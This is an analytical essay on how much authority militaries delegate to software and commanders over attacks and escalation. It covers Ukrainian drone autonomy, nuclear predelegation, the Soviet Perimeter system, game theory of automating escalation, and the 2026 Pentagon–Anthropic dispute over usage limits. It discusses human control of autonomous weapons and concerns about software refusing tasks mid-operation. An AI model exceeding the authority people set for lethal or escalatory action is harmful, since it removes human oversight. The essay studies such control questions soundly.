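Operators in Ukraine steer most small attack drones by radio, using live video from the drone's camera. As a drone dives towards a vehicle, hills and trees weaken the signal and jammers near the target drown it out, so the operator often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres. Engineers on both sides responded by adding a small computer to the drone. The operator marks a target while the link still works, and the software then keeps the target in the centre of the camera's view and flies the drone into it.

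Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who now works at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of almost seven, an improvement that few commanders short of drones and pilots would turn down.

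Operators delegate little to a drone that continues its attack after losing its link to them. A person still picks the target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The operator mainly gives up the chance to call off the attack once the link is lost, for example if the target vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

There is less evidence of machines choosing targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, whose onboard computer can search for targets and select them. That account comes from one side in the war and doesn't establish how often the drone has attacked without a person choosing the target. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times. After people choose the target, the software lets a few drones coordinate among themselves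 when each should strike. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports Bondar's view that technology for flying with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

Both armies have also responded to jamming by controlling some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which the drone unreels for many kilometres as it flies. Jammers cannot block the cable's signal, so the operator can steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags. Whether lost communications lead armies to delegate more therefore depends on how serious these drawbacks are.

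People appear to have kept authority over wider escalation even where drones control their own final approach to a target. Ukraine's security service said that in the June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. But President Zelensky said he had personally overseen the operation, which took 18 months to prepare.

Decisions about American missiles also stayed with senior leaders, although the limits changed. In May 2024 President Biden let Ukraine fire some American weapons at targets just inside Russia, near Kharkiv. In November he let it use longer-range ATACMS missiles against Russian territory. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon had since blocked some long-range strikes through a review procedure. Keeping a decision with a president therefore doesn't keep the limits fixed,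 but it does allow them to be tightened again.

The war is only a modest test of the fifth condition, because a drone that flies 15 km over an existing front could widen the conflict in only a few ways. Avoiding escalation would depend far more on the limits if weapons could search for targets for hours deep inside a nuclear-armed state.

### When commanders may act without the president

In a nuclear war, the first missiles might kill the president before he could order a reply. An enemy who thinks that killing the leaders will prevent retaliation has a reason to try it. Governments can remove that reason by giving others advance authority to retaliate, which is known as predelegation.

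President Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons for more than shooting down bombers. Declassified instructions from 1959, which the National Security Archive obtained and published, also let a few senior commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force.

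By 1968 the plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or put him out of reach, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional. That October, President Johnson approved changes that let commanders respond against one country alone and on a smaller scale, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Officials had left the earlier instruction in place for years, and it might have turned a limited war into a global one, but they corrected it before any such attack came.

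The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. A lock that needs a code from the president makes unauthorised use less likely, but it can also stop the weapon from working if the president is dead or the radio is out. Predelegation makes the weapon more likely to work in those cases, but it also makes unauthorised use more likely. Governments that fear losing their leaders see "always" as more urgent, so they accept a higher risk that weapons will be used without a legitimate order.

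The Soviet Union's solution was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former officers, especially Valery Yarynich, whose account David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether the General Staff could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the General Staff was cut off, a small crew in a deep bunker would have authority to launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

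Soviet planners considered running Perimeter without a crew and rejected the idea. Yarynich argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation didn't depend on his survival. This is a serious argument for some automation, since a machine that preserves the option to respond can give people more time. But the benefit depends on the sensors and the crew being right when every ordinary source of information has failed.

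### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew had probably not been told. B-59 carried one nuclear torpedo. It had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was severe.

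Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, later said that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine's brigade who was aboard, helped to calm Savitsky. Other veterans doubted parts of this story. Arkhipov's account, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, puts the danger later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired close to it. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and responded.

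Accounts of the orders differ as well. Moscow had formally reserved the decision to use the torpedo, but some officers remembered being told before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans attacked and made a hole in their hull. The weapon had no lock that required a code from Moscow. If Orlov was right, the torpedo wasn't fired without Moscow's permission because of the people who happened to be on board.

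On Arkhipov's submarine, software programmed to fire when explosions hit near the hull and Moscow was silent would have fired. Heat and anger would not have affected its decision, though, and engineers could have given it a stricter rule, such as firing only after damage to the hull. But they would have had to anticipate this situation when they wrote the rule, while Arkhipov only had to doubt, at the time, that the Americans were trying to sink him.

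### Why central control grew tighter

There is also good historical evidence that states can take back authority they have delegated. In December 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, and later administrations extended the locks to most of the arsenal. No commander ever used a nuclear weapon under predelegated authority.

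That record is reassuring about rogue officers, since for years many people had the authority or the physical means to fire nuclear weapons and none did. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened under the conditions the instructions were written for, because no enemy ever attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or cut off its president in a war.

Locks also came last to the weapons with the worst communications. Crews of American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the submarine until the late 1990s. British crews still can, and each submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister on what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Even an installed lock may not work as intended. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros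 until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Once a president had missiles in hidden submarines and could wait, tighter control had little military downside. A conventional fleet within range of hundreds of missiles cannot safely wait, so its commanders will have a stronger case when they ask for more authority in advance.

### A game between two states

The third pressure comes from a rival. Suppose two states each choose whether to let software decide to widen an attack, for example to a new category of target, or to leave that decision to people. If only one state automates, it gains 4 points by acting first and the other loses 6, assuming that losing ships hurts a state more than sinking its rival's ships helps it. Each state that automates also adds a risk of a war neither wants, which takes *r* points from both.

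| State A | State B | Result for A and B if *r* = 2 | Result for A and B if *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | People decide | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Software decides | People decide | 2, −8 | −1, −11 |
| People decide | Software decides | −8, 2 | −11, −1 |
| Software decides | Software decides | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

When *r* is 2, state A should automate if B keeps people in charge, because 2 is better than 0. It should also automate if B automates, because −4 is better than −8. B's position is the same, so both automate and end up with −4, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its word.

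When *r* is 5, a state that trusts its rival to keep people in charge should also keep people in charge, because 0 is better than −1. It should automate only if it expects the rival to automate, because −10 is slightly better than −11. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, each state should keep people in charge if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

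More generally, if *r* is smaller than both the gain from acting first and the loss from acting second, a state does best to automate, whatever its rival does. If *r* is larger than the gain but smaller than the loss, both states prefer to keep people in charge as long as each can count on the other to do the same. If *r* is larger than both, a state should keep people in charge even if its rival doesn't.

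The first question is therefore how much speed matters for this particular decision. Seconds are decisive when a ship intercepts a missile, but seldom when a government considers bombing a new set of airfields. An hour's delay would matter most to a force that could be destroyed within that hour. For nuclear weapons hidden in submarines, the gain from speed and the loss from delay are both small, so a state can hold back from delegating whatever its rival does. Many conventional decisions on escalation are probably like this too, or fit the assurance game.

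The size of *r* matters as much and is harder to estimate. If each state would lose 1,000 points in an accidental war, the two versions of the game differ only in whether each automated system adds a 0.2 or a 0.5 per cent chance of one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 0.2 per cent, testers would need about 1,500 realistic crises without a war. A government therefore has to guess, and if it underestimates the danger, it will believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it isn't.

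In the assurance game, each state also needs to know what the other has chosen. Satellite images can show how many ships a state has, but not whether a person approves a ship's counter-attacks. The understanding between Trump and Xi might give each side some confidence, but there is no known way to check that either is keeping to it. Rivals may also mistake each other's automated missile defences for automated escalation and respond by automating more than they need to.

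The game treats each state as a single player making one choice. In practice, procurement officials, fleet commanders and software suppliers may each take a small step that doesn't look like a decision to automate escalation. The Pentagon's actions in 2026, outside the pressures of any single battle, are therefore worth examining.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent it to senior officials and commanders on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says that this and two other memoranda together set a "wartime-speed" agenda. The strategy told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so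 that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows.

The Pentagon's main reason was competition. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which does not reliably do what its users intend. In the terms of the game, the Pentagon judges that the loss from acting second exceeds *r*. That may be correct for translation or logistics, where mistakes do little harm, but wrong for software that helps plan attacks.

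The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI unless a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09, which Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite, is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of the directive's weapons review. Nothing public shows that it has done so.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, who proposed human approval for each target in their 2025 paper, are wary of the push for rapid adoption. Their *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the Department of War's AI strategy as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". That overstates the change in formal authority, since the strategy doesn't transfer any decision on war to software, but it is more accurate about influence. The strategy's seven leading projects include drone swarms and "battle management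 agents", according to the department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. These agents are to support work from campaign planning down to single attacks. A campaign plan contains many of the choices that widen a war, so this project comes closest to decisions on escalation, although it does so through advice.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. After talks broke down in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth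 designated it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally use for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His claim goes beyond the two restrictions at issue in court. The Pentagon has a real military concern, because a commander can't plan around software that might refuse a task halfway through an operation.

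Anthropic's stated reason is that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Seventeen former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the company in a court filing on 20 October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they said the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons later. They also warned that no developer could promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get the developer blacklisted.

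The courts have split because the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found its technology no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

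The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided.

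Neither side is arguing about who may start or widen a war. Anthropic's restriction covers weapons that kill without human involvement, and the company could honour it while Claude advised a president to escalate. The "any lawful use" standard doesn't put software in charge of escalation, but it restricts software only where the law does. Except on nuclear weapons, American law has few rules about which escalatory decisions software may make.

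The dispute matters more for whether limits last. A commander can't easily loosen a supplier's restriction in the middle of a battle, particularly if engineers have trained it into the model. The appeals court counted this against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. But nobody elected the company, and it could change its terms or lose the contract to a rival that imposes no such restriction. A statute would also prevent a commander from loosening the limit, and the limit would not depend on a supplier.

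### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems on 30 September 2026. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also complained that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures for buying equipment, Military Times reported. The command would link soldiers directly with engineers and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. These decisions are about developing and buying equipment, not when to shoot, and Ukraine's experience does suggest they should be made quickly.

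Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces and "deliver persistent combat power". The wording Vincent quotes does not mention escalation or give the command authority over it.

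The idea has support beyond the administration. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would require a robotics command, responsible for training, doctrine and the operational use of these systems. Defense Daily reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has been more doubtful. Whoever writes the doctrine will shape which acts officers reserve for people. A command that exists to expand autonomy will have an institutional interest in looser limits, just as Strategic Air Command had an interest in weapons that would always fire.

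A related project could make those limits easy to change. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that would put one operator in charge of many different uncrewed vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that commanders should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language. The brigade commander could then enlarge the permitted box for the squadron in the disputed valley with a spoken sentence. If he enlarged it by a quarter after each lost outpost, eight of these moderate increases would make it about six times as large.

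Engineers could put a code lock, like those on nuclear weapons, on the drones' limits instead of on the drones themselves. The commander could shrink the box at any time, but the software would accept a larger one only with a code from the theatre commander, or from the head of government if the box crossed the river. Any enlargement would lapse after a day, and each request would show the original box beside the proposed one. As with nuclear locks, jamming may stop the code from arriving when the army most needs it. The drones would then keep their old limits, and the army might lose another outpost.
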